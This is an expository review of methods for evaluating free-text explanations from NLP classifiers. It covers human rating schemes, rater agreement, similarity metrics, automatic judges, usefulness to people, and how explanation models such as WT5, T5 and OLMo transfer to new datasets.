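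*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) rates explanations from 1 to 7 on coverage, non-redundancy, consistency with the predicted label, and overall quality. Explanations lose points for including elements that aren't in the input. This suits film reviews, but it would penalize the explanation that a government may fear violence from protesters. Kunz and colleagues ask whether an explanation adds new information, which they treat as a possible strength.

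### One explanation and three raters

Researchers also have to combine the answers of several raters. Marasović and colleagues average them on their four-step scale, which runs from 0 for "no" to 1 for "yes". Suppose a model labels the pair about the man chopping wood "contradiction" and explains, "The man is busy." One rater answers "yes" (1). Another answers "weak yes" (2/3), because busy people are usually awake. The third answers "weak no" (1/3), because the explanation doesn't mention sleep. The score is the average:

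(1 + 2/3 + 1/3) / 3 = 2/3

The explanation would pass by majority vote, since two of the three answers are on the "yes" side. It would fail the stricter test that Wiegreffe and colleagues applied to GPT-3, which required all three raters to accept an explanation. An explanation with three "weak yes" answers would also average 2/3, but it would pass both tests.

Percentages from different papers are therefore hard to compare. WT5-11B's explanations on e-SNLI passed almost three times as often as GPT-3's on SNLI, but WT5-11B's needed approval from only three of five raters, so much of the gap could come from the difference in approval rules.

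### Similarity to a human explanation

Automatically comparing an explanation with a human-written reference avoids the cost of raters, but it penalizes good explanations that are worded differently. It also gives misleading scores when the classifier is wrong. The reference justifies the gold label, so when a model predicts another label, its explanation scores higher on BLEU if it contradicts that prediction, as Hase and colleagues point out. For example, a model that labels the wood-chopping pair "neutral" and then writes "A man cannot chop wood while he is asleep" can get a perfect score for an explanation that contradicts its label.

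There can also be several good reasons for one label. A paraphrase of the annotator's reason scores well on BERTScore, but a different reason that is just as good may not.

Similarity scores sometimes agree with human ratings. Kunz and colleagues compared two GPT-2 models, one trained only to write explanations and one trained to predict labels as well. On ECQA, the explanation-only model had the higher BERTScore (0.31 against 0.25), and raters also preferred its explanations. But in an experiment described below, BERTScore was almost unrelated to whether an explanation helped people answer a question.

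### What ratings respond to

Hase and colleagues collected ratings for 200 examples each from CommonsenseQA and SNLI. Each example came with five explanations in random order, one written by a person and one from each of the four designs being compared. Three workers per example each rated all five. To screen out careless workers, the researchers picked explanations that contradicted the answers they came with and discarded the responses of anyone who had rated these too highly. This removed about a quarter of the responses and left 902.

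They then tested what predicted the ratings. A T5 model, used as an observer, predicted the classifier's output from the explanation alone, from the input alone, and from both. The strongest predictor of the ratings was whether the observer was correct from the explanation alone, which is their test for label leakage, with regression coefficients of 0.21 on CommonsenseQA and 0.27 on SNLI (*p* < 0.001 for both). Being correct from both the input and the explanation had coefficients of 0.14 on CommonsenseQA (*p* = 0.07) and 0.20 on SNLI (*p* = 0.03).

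These effects are small on a five-point scale. Explanations that gave away the label averaged 2.58 on CommonsenseQA and 3.21 on SNLI, compared with 2.44 and 3.02 for the others. The rating instructions account for some of the difference. Workers were told to give low ratings to explanations that support the wrong answer, and these explanations count as non-leaking because they don't reveal the classifier's output.

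Still, a developer who selects explanations by their ratings will tend to pick ones that make the label obvious. The ratings had no clear relationship with the leakage-adjusted score, which measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict the classifier's output after accounting for leakage.

Human raters can also like explanations that are untrue. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) compared several kinds of explanation for product or content recommendations. Human raters favoured a kind whose claims about the user's preferences and the system's workings could not have been correct. Language models rating the same explanations preferred those based only on the user's history.

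People's ratings on separate criteria tended to be correlated. When they thought a recommendation was good, they usually also rated its explanation highly for scrutability, roughly how easily a user could check or correct the system. That correlation was 0.61 higher among people than among language models. A scheme with several criteria may therefore measure one general impression several times.

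People and language models in that study seemed to prefer dense, detailed explanations. In contrast, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues found that when language models' explanations failed their rubric, it was mainly for lack of conciseness and rarely for word choice or cohesion. Their rubric includes conciseness as a criterion, while raters giving a general score may take length as a sign of effort.

### How far do raters agree with each other?

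Kunz and colleagues rated explanations themselves for 200 examples from each of ECQA and e-SNLI. For each example, three of the researchers answered the five questions about a human explanation and one explanation from each GPT-2 model. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers. The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha for the question about valid reasoning, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

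| Source of explanation | Well-formed | Supports label | Factually correct | Valid reasoning | New information | Alpha (valid reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA: people | 60.3 | 68.2 | 59.3 | 49.0 | 17.3 | 0.18 |
| ECQA: explanation-only model | 57.3 | 51.3 | 44.3 | 28.5 | 12.6 | 0.48 |
| ECQA: label-and-explanation model | 60.7 | 32.0 | 33.3 | 10.7 | 21.1 | 0.43 |
| e-SNLI: people | 83.3 | 87.3 | 86.0 | 77.2 | 5.2 | −0.06 |
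| e-SNLI: explanation-only model | 86.8 | 80.7 | 75.5 | 67.0 | 1.8 | 0.65 |
| e-SNLI: label-and-explanation model | 83.0 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 68.8 | 1.2 | 0.54 |

The raters agreed much less about human explanations than about generated ones. Going by the figures for e-SNLI, two raters disagreed about the validity of roughly 37 percent of the human explanations, but only about 15 percent of the explanation-only model's. Kunz and colleagues see this as a sign that the human data is of mixed quality. It may also be that GPT-2's mistakes are obvious, while human explanations are more often debatable.

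If that is right, raters will probably agree less as models improve, because more of the explanations will be good enough that raters could reasonably disagree about them. Detecting small differences between strong systems will then require more raters.

The human-written ECQA explanations did badly partly because each one had to justify or reject a single answer choice. Many rejected choices are merely less likely than the right one, and it is hard to explain why such a choice is wrong without mentioning the better one.

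### Automatic judges

A trained model can also rate explanations without a reference. Yang and colleagues compared four such models with human ratings using rank correlation, which is 1 when a model puts the explanations in the same order as people do and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.48 for the acceptability score, 0.39 for Themis and 0.12 for Auto-J. Themis and Auto-J are language models trained to grade many kinds of text.

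The acceptability score probably did best because it was trained on human judgments of this kind of explanation, including explanations of SNLI pairs. Its correlation of 0.48 may be high enough for comparing two models' average scores over thousands of explanations, but it is too low for deciding whether a particular explanation is good.

The fourth judge, TigerScore, had a weak correlation of −0.22, whose direction is hard to interpret. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *TIGERScore*, trained it to list the errors in a text and give each a penalty between −0.5 and −5. The score is the sum of the penalties, so a perfect text gets 0 and higher scores are better. On this scale, a correlation of −0.22 would mean that people slightly preferred explanations with lower scores. But Yang and colleagues describe smaller TigerScore values as better. If they dropped the minus signs from the scores,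 −0.22 would mean slight agreement with people.

Newer tests use general-purpose language models as judges, with mixed results. In *Efficient Code Analysis via Graph Representation Learning-Guided Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o and two security practitioners scored explanations of whether code was malicious. GPT-4o's scores had rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.88 with the practitioners' average, depending on the criterion. The practitioners' scores had correlations of 0.63 to 0.81 with each other.

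This doesn't mean that GPT-4o judged better than a practitioner, because averaging two people's scores cancels some of their individual quirks and makes the average easier to match than either person's scores. The agreement is still much closer than any that Yang and colleagues found, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

Agreement was poorer in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026), which concerns a classifier for cases at the European Court of Human Rights. Its explanations are passages copied from the case documents. Versions of Llama, Mixtral and Gemma judged whether the passages supported the outcome and were sufficient for it, and the researchers compared their answers with a legal expert's. Agreement was at best fair, with a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4 (like alpha, kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 for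 perfect agreement). These figures are unreliable because they come from only 30 documents. The models also often disagreed with each other.

These judges were probably weaker than GPT-4o, and the legal task is harder for a non-expert than most text classification. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues tried six language models as judges on their rubric, and GPT-4o's ratings came closest to those of two expert evaluators. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* also found that larger models tended to agree more with people. Current models may well do better than these figures suggest, but their performance also depends on the task. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning* (2025) cites a test on 20 language datasets in which models' ability to reproduce human judgments varied greatly across datasets.

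A developer who wants to use an automatic judge should therefore first have people rate a sample from the same task. If those people barely agree with each other, matching their average closely is a poor target for the judge. In the recommender study, language models' ratings agreed with each other more than people's did, but that may be because the models share the same preferences.

### Ratings and help to a classifier

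In the title of Kunz and colleagues' paper, "downstream utility" means how much explanations help another model, not people. They gave BERT a question or sentence pair with a generated explanation and measured its accuracy. The table shows results after BERT was trained on explanations from the same source as those in the test.

| What BERT reads | ECQA accuracy | e-SNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Input only | 33.8% | 89.8% |
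| Input and explanation from the explanation-only model | 46.0% | 86.6% |
| Input and explanation from the label-and-explanation model | 46.8% | 86.3% |
| Input and human explanation | 94.5% | 99.3% |

On ECQA, raters found valid reasoning in 28.5 percent of the explanation-only model's explanations and 10.7 percent of the label-and-explanation model's, but BERT did no better with the explanation-only model's output. The label-and-explanation model added new information more often, though 63.7 percent of the explanations with new information were factually wrong. Kunz and colleagues suggest that wrong statements can still supply useful context.

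One of their examples asks how an archaeologist felt on seeing artifacts he knew were fake, and the answer to reject is "painful memories". The explanation-only model wrote, "Painful memories is not a feeling." The other model wrote that a person "in fear of being embarrassed is called a bad person". This explanation is nonsense, but the word "embarrassed" might lead BERT to a better answer. Alternatively, because the second model learned to predict labels, its phrasing might reveal its prediction.

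There is little evidence for a general mismatch between ratings and usefulness. It comes from two generators on one dataset, because the generators had similar ratings on e-SNLI. BERT was also unusually weak on ECQA, where guessing would give 20 percent. Without explanations, Rajani and colleagues' BERT did far better on five-choice CommonsenseQA questions. A stronger classifier might benefit less from nonsensical explanations that happen to contain a useful word.

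### Do explanations help people answer?

*Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested directly whether explanations help people. Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualification test answered a question, read a model's explanation, and answered again. Five workers did this for each question, and the researchers took the majority answer before and after the explanation.

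The questions came from StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require combining several facts, and OpenBookQA, which has multiple-choice science questions. The researchers avoided NLI and CommonsenseQA because people are already good at them, which leaves little room for an explanation to help.

An explanation counted as useful if people answered wrongly before reading it and correctly afterwards. If they were right both times, it counted as "unsure", because they may not have needed it. If they were wrong afterwards, it counted as not useful, whatever they had answered at first. The explanations came from T5-Large trained on the full dataset, a 3-billion-parameter T5 trained on 128 examples, and GPT-3 with six examples in its prompt.

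| Dataset and model | Useful | Right both times | Wrong after reading | Total right after reading | Model's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA: GPT-3 | 20.3% | 53.9% | 25.8% | 74.2% | 60.0% |
| StrategyQA: T5-3B | 18.1% | 46.7% | 35.2% | 64.8% | 56.7% |
| StrategyQA: T5-Large | 15.1% | 40.8% | 44.1% | 55.9% | 67.0% |
| OpenBookQA: GPT-3 | 16.1% | 29.7% | 54.2% | 45.8% | 55.6% |
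| OpenBookQA: T5-3B | 14.9% | 34.5% | 50.6% | 49.4% | 56.7% |
| OpenBookQA: T5-Large | 14.9% | 25.3% | 59.8% | 40.2% | 65.7% |

Averaged over the models, only 18 percent of the explanations were useful on StrategyQA and 15 percent on OpenBookQA. T5-Large answered most accurately on both datasets, but people did worst after reading its explanations. Across individual questions, an explanation's usefulness was almost unrelated to whether the model had answered correctly, with an association of 0.035 on StrategyQA and 0.022 on OpenBookQA (on a scale from 0 to 1). Its association with BERTScore was also weak, at 0.041 and 0.055.

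The definition of "useful" is strict because it excludes any explanation that made people more confident in a right answer. "Not useful" combines people who stayed wrong with people whom the explanation misled, so readers can't tell from these figures how many people changed a right answer to a wrong one, or how much accuracy changed after people read the explanations.

An explanation could be useful without being true. For the question of whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, one explanation was that the movement "began in the late 1600's" and that Capone was born in 1888. The date for the movement is wrong by more than two centuries, but the explanation led people to the right answer, "yes". Another explanation misled people about whether the rapper 50 Cent gets along with Jeffrey Atkins. It described Atkins as having recorded with 50 Cent and having a reputation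 as a good friend, and people answered "yes" when the right answer was "no".

Joshi and colleagues also had workers judge eight properties of the StrategyQA explanations, including grammar, factual validity, new information and support for the predicted label. No single property or pair of properties was enough to predict usefulness. In their statistical model of all the properties, support for the predicted label didn't make an explanation more useful. This makes sense, since an explanation that argues well for a wrong answer will mislead people. The result also means that asking whether an explanation supports the label, as Narang and colleagues did for WT5, is a poor way to tell whether it will help someone.

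Whether an explanation helped people answer related questions was a better guide. The researchers used GPT-3 to help write variants of each StrategyQA question, such as a rephrased version or one with the opposite answer. People who read useful explanations got better at answering these variants, while those who read explanations that were not useful often got worse. This decline is clearer evidence that some explanations mislead people who would otherwise have answered correctly.

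The researchers turned this into an automatic score, GEN-U, by having small T5 models answer the variants with and without the explanation. GEN-U's association with usefulness was 0.227, which is still low but well above the 0.035 association for the model's accuracy. Training T5-Large to score higher on GEN-U raised the share of useful explanations from 15.1 to 17.0 percent and cut the share that were not useful from 44.1 to 40.2 percent, but the model's accuracy fell by two points.

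These models are far weaker than current ones, which get more facts right and would probably be useful more often. But a more capable model can also make a wrong answer sound more convincing, so its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

### Better decisions or more trust?

Someone using a text classifier usually sees both the label and the explanation, and has to decide whether to accept the label. An explanation can improve these decisions by helping people tell right labels from wrong ones. It can also just make people trust every label more, and overall accuracy may not show which of these happened.

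Suppose a classifier labels 100 reviews as positive or negative and gets 90 right. Without explanations, people accept 80 of the 90 right labels and 5 of the 10 wrong ones, and reverse the rest. Their final answers are right for 80 + 5 = 85 reviews. With persuasive explanations, they accept 89 of the right labels and 9 of the wrong ones, so they are right on 89 + 1 = 90, the same number as if they had accepted every label. Their accuracy has risen by five percentage points, but they now catch one of the classifier's errors instead of five.

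A test of explanations for this purpose should therefore report separately how often people accept right labels and how often they accept wrong ones, and include a group that sees the labels without explanations. In their experiment, Joshi and colleagues measured changes in people's answers, but not people's trust in a classifier.

They do cite earlier work with a text classifier. Carton, Mei and Resnick reported in 2020 that feature-based explanations, which show how much parts of the input mattered, did not help people detect misclassified comments in a test on online toxicity. A free-text explanation could help more if it gave a reason that the reader could check against the comment. But an explanation written to support whatever label the classifier has chosen, as WT5's are, will support that label even when it is wrong.

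## How well do explanations hold up on new kinds of text?

People have written explanations for only a few kinds of text. SNLI pairs, for example, describe everyday scenes in photographs, but a developer may want explanations for product reviews or claims about climate change. How well a model explains a new kind of text depends on whether its training data included labels for that kind of text without explanations, labels with a few explanations, or neither. Researchers call all three cases "out of domain", although the task is much harder when the model wasn't trained on the new kind of text at all.

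### WT5 with labels from the new text

Narang and colleagues trained WT5-11B on a mixture of e-SNLI, with its explanations, and MNLI, with labels only. MNLI (also called MultiNLI) is an NLI dataset that covers ten genres of written and spoken English. In testing, they put "explain" before MNLI pairs, so the model had to apply what it had learned from e-SNLI's explanations to a dataset it had only learned to label. They did the same with Movie Reviews, which has explanations, and IMDb, a larger set of film reviews with labels only.

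These datasets have no human explanations to compare with, so the researchers used the same rating procedure as before. The table includes the earlier results on e-SNLI and Movie Reviews for comparison.

| Explanations in training | Tested on | Label accuracy | Explanations rated correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | e-SNLI | 92.3% | 90% |
| e-SNLI | MNLI | 91.5% | 82% |
| Movie Reviews | Movie Reviews | 99.0% | 94% |
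| Movie Reviews | IMDb | 97.2% | 94% |
| Movie Reviews | Amazon product reviews | 98.1% | not rated |

With 100 rated examples per dataset, the drop from 90 to 82 percent could be due to chance. In one MNLI pair, the premise mentions instructions passed to pilots, and the hypothesis adds that they were about how to engage. WT5 labelled the pair "neutral" and wrote, "The instructions could be about anything, not necessarily how to engage." The e-SNLI annotators gave the same kind of reason for captions, and it works equally well here.

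The IMDb result is weaker evidence of transfer, because IMDb and Movie Reviews both consist of film reviews. Amazon reviews are a bigger change, since they cover many kinds of product. For this test, the researchers also trained the model on Movie Reviews without explanations, so that it could learn how the word "explain" should change its output for the same reviews. The model produced explanations for almost all the Amazon reviews, averaging 2.2 copied passages each. But nobody rated the explanations, so the test shows only that the model responds to "explain" on product reviews.

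The paper also appears to describe the Amazon labels backwards, with one- and two-star reviews as positive and four- and five-star reviews as negative. The model labelled a review headed "Great TV" as positive, so the mistake is probably only in the text.

Narang and colleagues went furthest from the original task by training a model on e-SNLI explanations and testing it on CoS-E questions. The model had seen the right answers to CoS-E training questions, but no explanations of them. To get it to explain its answers, the researchers had to make the two tasks look alike. This required both replacing "cos_e" and "question:" in the questions with "nli" and "premise:", and adding the three NLI labels to each e-SNLI input as if they were answer choices.

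The model then explained most of its answers, but the paper gives only four examples, which the researchers selected. In one, the model's explanation for why a person can get a bass fiddle from a music store is that the fiddle "is an instrument". Without ratings of a random sample, these examples show only that such transfer is possible.

### The same NLI dataset without its labels

Two years earlier, Camburu and colleagues had trained a network on e-SNLI alone to predict a label and then explain it. They tested it on MNLI and on SICK, whose creators produced sentence pairs for NLI by applying rules to existing sentences, including image captions.

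The researchers graded the explanations for the first 100 test pairs in each dataset, giving partial credit for incomplete ones. The last column covers only the pairs that the network labelled correctly.

| Tested on | Label accuracy | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| SICK | 53.54% | 30.64% |
| MNLI | 57.16% | 1.92% |

The MNLI figure would correspond to one correct explanation out of 52. The wrong explanations on SICK were generally true and on topic, whereas those on MNLI were mostly nonsense or off-topic. The network labelled MNLI slightly more accurately than SICK, so label accuracy did not reveal how poor its MNLI explanations were.

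T5's initial training included MNLI labels, but these can explain only part of the gap between 1.92 percent and WT5's 82 percent. The older network was much weaker even on SNLI, where only about a third of its explanations were correct. It could also write only about 12,000 words, all of which had appeared at least 15 times in e-SNLI, so it often had no words for the subject of an MNLI pair. T5 had already learned from web text to write about many subjects. The grading also differed, because Camburu and colleagues scored their network's explanations themselves, while WT5's only had to satisfy three of five crowdworkers.

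### Fifty explanations for a new task

A developer who already has labels for a new task could also write a few dozen explanations for it. In *Few-Shot Out-of-Domain Transfer Learning of Natural Language Explanations*, Yordanov, Kocijan and colleagues (2022) tested how best to combine these with e-SNLI, using T5-Base and two target tasks. In WinoGrande, the model chooses which of two names or nouns fills a gap in a sentence. In ComVE, it picks the more nonsensical of two sentences.

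The researchers trained on about 39,000 labelled examples from WinoGrande or 10,000 from ComVE, with 50 explanations for the target task. They wrote the WinoGrande explanations themselves because the dataset had none.

They compared four training orders, which they call M1 to M4. They also tested models that never saw e-SNLI and models that never saw an explanation for the target task. In the table, "then" separates training stages and a plus sign marks data mixed in one stage. Raters used the four-step scale from "no" to "yes", converted here to 0 to 100.

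| Training | WinoGrande: accuracy | WinoGrande: explanations | ComVE: accuracy | ComVE: explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target labels, then 50 explanations | 59.7% | 34.7 | 87.8% | 31.4 |
| Target labels + 50 explanations | 57.2% | 35.9 | 83.1% | 27.7 |
| e-SNLI, then target labels | 60.2% | 8.7 | 85.7% | 28.9 |
| e-SNLI + target labels | 58.0% | 8.3 | 76.2% | 23.9 |
| M1: e-SNLI + target labels + 50 explanations | 53.6% | 28.3 | 82.8% | 40.2 |
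| M2: e-SNLI + target labels, then 50 explanations | 56.0% | 44.1 | 80.6% | 40.6 |
| M3: e-SNLI, then target labels + 50 explanations | 54.6% | 29.6 | 85.5% | 38.6 |
| M4: e-SNLI, then target labels, then 50 explanations | 58.2% | 41.9 | 86.5% | 48.5 |

Fifty explanations from the target task made a large difference. On WinoGrande, models that had only e-SNLI explanations scored below 9, while the best model with 50 WinoGrande explanations scored 44.1. Using e-SNLI also raised the best score by about 8 points on WinoGrande and 17 on ComVE, compared with training on the target task alone.

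Yordanov and colleagues conclude that the 50 explanations need their own stage at the end of training. The WinoGrande results clearly support this, since M1 and M3, which mixed the explanations with the labels, did worse than models that had never seen e-SNLI. In that mix, only about one WinoGrande example in 800 has an explanation. The ComVE results are less consistent. A separate stage made almost no difference when e-SNLI and the target labels were mixed (M1 and M2), but added 10 points when e-SNLI came first (M3 and M4).

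The scores of the two models without target explanations are also the closest evidence to a human rating of WT5's transfer from e-SNLI to CoS-E. These scores are low, which suggests that the selected CoS-E examples may be much better than typical ones. However, T5-Base is a fiftieth the size of WT5-11B, and Yordanov and colleagues did not reword the tasks to look alike, a step that Narang and colleagues had found necessary.

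Even the best scores are low. Many of the acceptable WinoGrande explanations only repeat the sentence with the gap filled in. On ComVE, the correct explanations either repeat the sensible sentence or negate the nonsensical one. For example, "One cannot insert his thumb into the car ignition switch" is true but gives no reason.

The WinoGrande scores are also uncertain. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy, and no model got above 60.2 percent. Out of 100 examples, people rated explanations only for those the model labelled correctly, so each score is based on roughly 55 to 60 explanations, many of them for lucky guesses. Each rater was also allowed to accept no more than 80 percent of the models' explanations, to make raters more critical, so the scores can't be fairly compared with WT5's 82 percent on MNLI.

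### Nineteen unseen datasets

In the largest of these studies, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned T5-Large and OLMo-7B on e-SNLI or e-FEVER, then tested them on 19 other datasets without giving them any labels or explanations from those datasets. e-FEVER consists of claims to check against Wikipedia passages, with explanations written by GPT-3. The researchers removed about 14 percent of its training examples because the explanations were clearly wrong, such as an explanation that the evidence was insufficient when the label was "supports".

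In all, 402 T5 models and 302 OLMo models were trained on 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 examples per class, or on the full dataset. With 64 examples per class, a model learned from 192 examples in total. The method of choosing the examples also varied.

Of the 19 test datasets, nine are for NLI and six are for fact-checking, on subjects such as medicine, climate change and COVID-19. The other four are for summary checking, which means deciding whether a summary is true to its news article. The models could treat all 19 as NLI, with the evidence or article as the premise and the claim or summary as the hypothesis. The researchers supplied the right evidence for each claim, so the models did not have to search for it.

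They left out MNLI and other datasets whose labeled examples were part of T5's initial training. T5 had still been trained on NLI as a task, whereas OLMo's initial training had included no curated NLI datasets.

The next table gives average results for four of the models. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, so rare labels count as much as common ones. Acceptability is a score from 0 to 1 assigned by the model trained on human judgments. These scores agreed only moderately with those of raters.

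| Model and training data | Macro F1: NLI | Macro F1: fact-checking | Macro F1: summaries | Acceptability: NLI | Acceptability: fact-checking | Acceptability: summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, all of e-SNLI | 58.4 | 55.6 | 52.8 | 0.444 | 0.289 | 0.196 |
| T5, all of e-FEVER | 55.7 | 58.4 | 57.1 | 0.185 | 0.177 | 0.224 |
| OLMo, e-SNLI, 128 per class | 55.0 | 55.2 | 58.3 | 0.386 | 0.262 | 0.179 |
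| OLMo, e-FEVER, 128 per class | 61.0 | 64.2 | 66.8 | 0.366 | 0.276 | 0.221 |

The predicted labels themselves were often poor on new datasets. T5 trained on all of e-SNLI was less accurate than always choosing the most common label on 5 of the 19 datasets, and at most 1.2 points more accurate on four others. On SICK, one of those four, it got 57.1 percent right, not much better than the 53.5 percent of the network that Camburu and colleagues had trained seven years earlier. T5 trained on e-FEVER got 82.4 percent on SICK, so the poor result came largely from the choice of training data.

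On average, training on e-FEVER gave better labels, while training on e-SNLI gave explanations with higher Acceptability. When OLMo was trained on 128 e-SNLI examples per class, it reached an average F1 of 86 on SNLI's own test set but 54 on the nine unseen datasets with three labels. When it was trained on the same number of e-FEVER examples, it scored lower on that dataset's own test set, at 69, but higher on the unseen datasets, at 59.

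For three of the four models, Acceptability was lower on fact-checking than on NLI, and lower still on summaries. Text length probably contributes, because the average premise has 9 to 48 words in the NLI datasets and 318 to 644 in the summary datasets. The model that scores Acceptability may also handle long text badly, since it was trained on short SNLI pairs.

### What human raters thought of them

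To check the automatic scores, Yang and colleagues had people rate explanations from 13 of the models on three datasets: SICK for NLI, VitaminC for fact-checking and XSUM Hallucination for summaries. For each model, they took explanations for 15 correctly labelled examples per class, 120 in total. Three people rated each explanation on the same four-step scale, here from 0 to 1.

Ratings fell much less than Acceptability did on the same explanations. The average rating was 0.655 on SICK, 0.621 on VitaminC and 0.567 on XSUM Hallucination, while Acceptability was 0.437, 0.363 and 0.202 respectively. The automatic score therefore probably overstates how much explanations deteriorate on long text. But raters may have been too lenient because they didn't read each article closely.

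One summary in XSUM Hallucination stated that a health watchdog was investigating a hospital trust's finances. The article named the investigator only as Monitor, a regulator. T5 trained on all of e-SNLI explained the label "entailment" with "monitor is the health watchdog", which connects the article to the summary, and raters gave it 0.778. An OLMo model trained on e-FEVER repeated the summary word for word and got a perfect 1.0. Raters could mark an explanation as "too trivial", and they chose this fault more often than any other across the study, but they still accepted the repeated summary.

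Ratings of individual explanations were also erratic. For a SICK pair labelled "contradiction", three models wrote the same sentence, "the relevant information about the claim is lacking in the context", which received average ratings of 0.889, 0.778 and 0.222. That sentence supports "neutral" rather than "contradiction". For the same pair, T5 trained on all of e-SNLI wrote that a large jump "does not imply" a jump onto a tall wall. This is also a reason for "neutral", yet all three raters fully accepted it.

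### Are a few examples really enough?

Yang and colleagues conclude that training on a few examples works about as well on new text as training on a full dataset. The table compares nine of the 13 rated models. "Filtered" means the researchers removed examples with low acceptability scores before choosing the training examples.

| Model and training data | Human rating | Acceptability of the rated explanations | Acceptability on all 19 datasets |
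|---|---|---|---|
| T5, e-SNLI, 64 per class | 0.621 | 0.369 | 0.259 |
| T5, e-SNLI, 64 per class, filtered | 0.679 | 0.418 | 0.281 |
| T5, all of e-SNLI | 0.678 | 0.519 | 0.343 |
| T5, e-FEVER, 128 per class, filtered | 0.611 | 0.328 | 0.256 |
| T5, all of e-FEVER | 0.653 | 0.309 | 0.191 |
| OLMo, e-SNLI, 128 per class, filtered | 0.643 | 0.491 | 0.303 |
| OLMo, all of e-SNLI | 0.408 | 0.194 | 0.111 |
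| OLMo, e-FEVER, 128 per class, filtered | 0.639 | 0.384 | 0.307 |
| OLMo, all of e-FEVER | 0.656 | 0.311 | 0.219 |

Apart from those for OLMo trained on all of e-SNLI, the human ratings are so close that most of the differences could be due to chance. They support the claim that training on 192 examples can work about as well as training on hundreds of thousands. The Acceptability scores are less consistent. T5 scored higher when trained on the full e-SNLI dataset than on small samples of it, but the reverse was true for e-FEVER.

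The comparison favours the small samples in two ways. First, the researchers trained hundreds of models on small samples and picked those with high F1 scores on the same three datasets that the raters then saw, but they included the models trained on full datasets whatever their scores. Second, they drew the small samples from sets of 5,000 examples, and the filter needs an explanation for each candidate, so a developer who had written only 192 explanations could not discard the worst and still have 192. Without the filter, T5's rating with 64 e-SNLI examples per class was 0.621 rather than 0.679, though the difference may be due to chance.

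OLMo trained on all of e-SNLI got by far the lowest rating, 0.408. Given a claim that Guns N' Roses is an American hard rock band, it correctly predicted "entailment" and generated the explanation "Guns is hard to form a hard hard hard hard." Yang and colleagues suggest the cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow dataset destroys abilities the model had before.

Too much repetition could also have caused the failure. OLMo was trained for ten passes over the full dataset, or more than five million examples counting repeats, and the researchers don't mention stopping early if results got worse. For T5, they used held-out e-SNLI examples to choose the training settings. They did only one training run of OLMo on the full dataset, so the result may not recur. Still, it shows that a developer can't assume training on more explanations is always safer, and that a model can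 output a correct label with a meaningless explanation.

### Do more accurate models explain better?

Yang and colleagues also found that models with higher F1 scores tended to have higher Acceptability, and concluded that more accurate models tend to explain better. Part of this link comes from how Acceptability was measured, because the scoring model received the gold label instead of the predicted label. Suppose a model labels the wood-chopping pair "neutral" and writes, "Not every man who chops wood is sleeping." The explanation fits the predicted label, but the scoring model scores it as a reason for "contradiction", so the score will probably be low. Each labelling mistake therefore tends to lower both F1 and Acceptability.

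People rated only explanations that came with correct labels. For T5 trained on all of e-SNLI, those explanations had an average Acceptability of 0.519. The model's average over every example in the same three datasets, weighted in the same proportions, was about 0.39. Wrong labels probably account for much of the difference, though some of it may arise because the rated sample had equal numbers from each class.

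Among the best models, too, a higher F1 does not always come with higher Acceptability. OLMo trained on 128 e-FEVER examples per class had the highest average F1 of the four models in the earlier table (63.2) and an Acceptability of 0.307. T5 trained on all of e-SNLI had a lower F1 (56.3) but a higher Acceptability (0.343).

That exception may come from the scoring model, which learned from judgments of explanations for SNLI pairs and may give higher scores to explanations in the style of e-SNLI. Among the explanations that people rated, those from T5 trained on all of e-SNLI scored 0.519 on Acceptability, and those from T5 trained on all of e-FEVER scored 0.309. People's own ratings were much closer, at 0.678 and 0.653. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that training the scoring model on SNLI could affect comparisons between the two datasets.

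A related concern is that filtering with one acceptability model and then scoring with a larger version of it might inflate the results. Filtering with Themis instead gave OLMo an average Acceptability of 0.303, compared with 0.307 with the usual filter. So the usual filter doesn't seem to have inflated the scores, but this test can't rule out a preference for the style of e-SNLI.

A fairer test of the link would give the scoring model the predicted label, or compare models only on examples that they all label correctly. The human ratings come closer to this, but they leave out every wrong label, so they can't show what a user would read when the classifier is wrong, which happens often on new text. Neither the raters nor the scoring model had information about how the classifier chose its labels, so these results measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

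### Larger models

Large instruction-following models can explain their labels on a new dataset without fine-tuning, but the best model for one kind of text may not be the best for another. Dhaini and colleagues had four such models explain e-SNLI pairs and health claims. GPT-4o mini generally had the best automatic scores on e-SNLI, while Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters led on the health claims. The differences were small when a language model graded the explanations.

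*MorphNLI* (2025) includes a small human evaluation of explanations by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. Four people scored explanations for 20 pairs each from SICK and MNLI as correct, partly correct or wrong. GPT-4o scored 62.5 percent on SICK and 92.5 percent on MNLI, and Llama scored 47.5 and 56.7 percent. Unlike Yang and colleagues' ratings, these include explanations of wrong labels. The pairs were harder than average because half of them were chosen from those that a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier had got wrong.

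GPT-4o's mistakes on SICK came from wrongly assuming that the two sentences were about the same scene, which it did in 6 of the 20 pairs. In one pair, the premise describes a dog with its head in a gift bag, and the hypothesis is that a red and brown dog is not digging its nose inside a holiday gift bag. GPT-4o called this a contradiction and explained that the second sentence denies what the first one states. But nothing in the pair indicates that the sentences are about the same dog.

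In SNLI that assumption is usually right, because both sentences refer to one photograph. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o had seen SNLI in training and applied the same assumption to SICK, where it doesn't hold. They also cite evidence that GPT models had seen MNLI's development examples, the source of the study's MNLI pairs. If so, the score of 92.5 percent doesn't measure performance on new text. Yang and colleagues chose T5 and OLMo partly to avoid this problem, because both models' training data are public.

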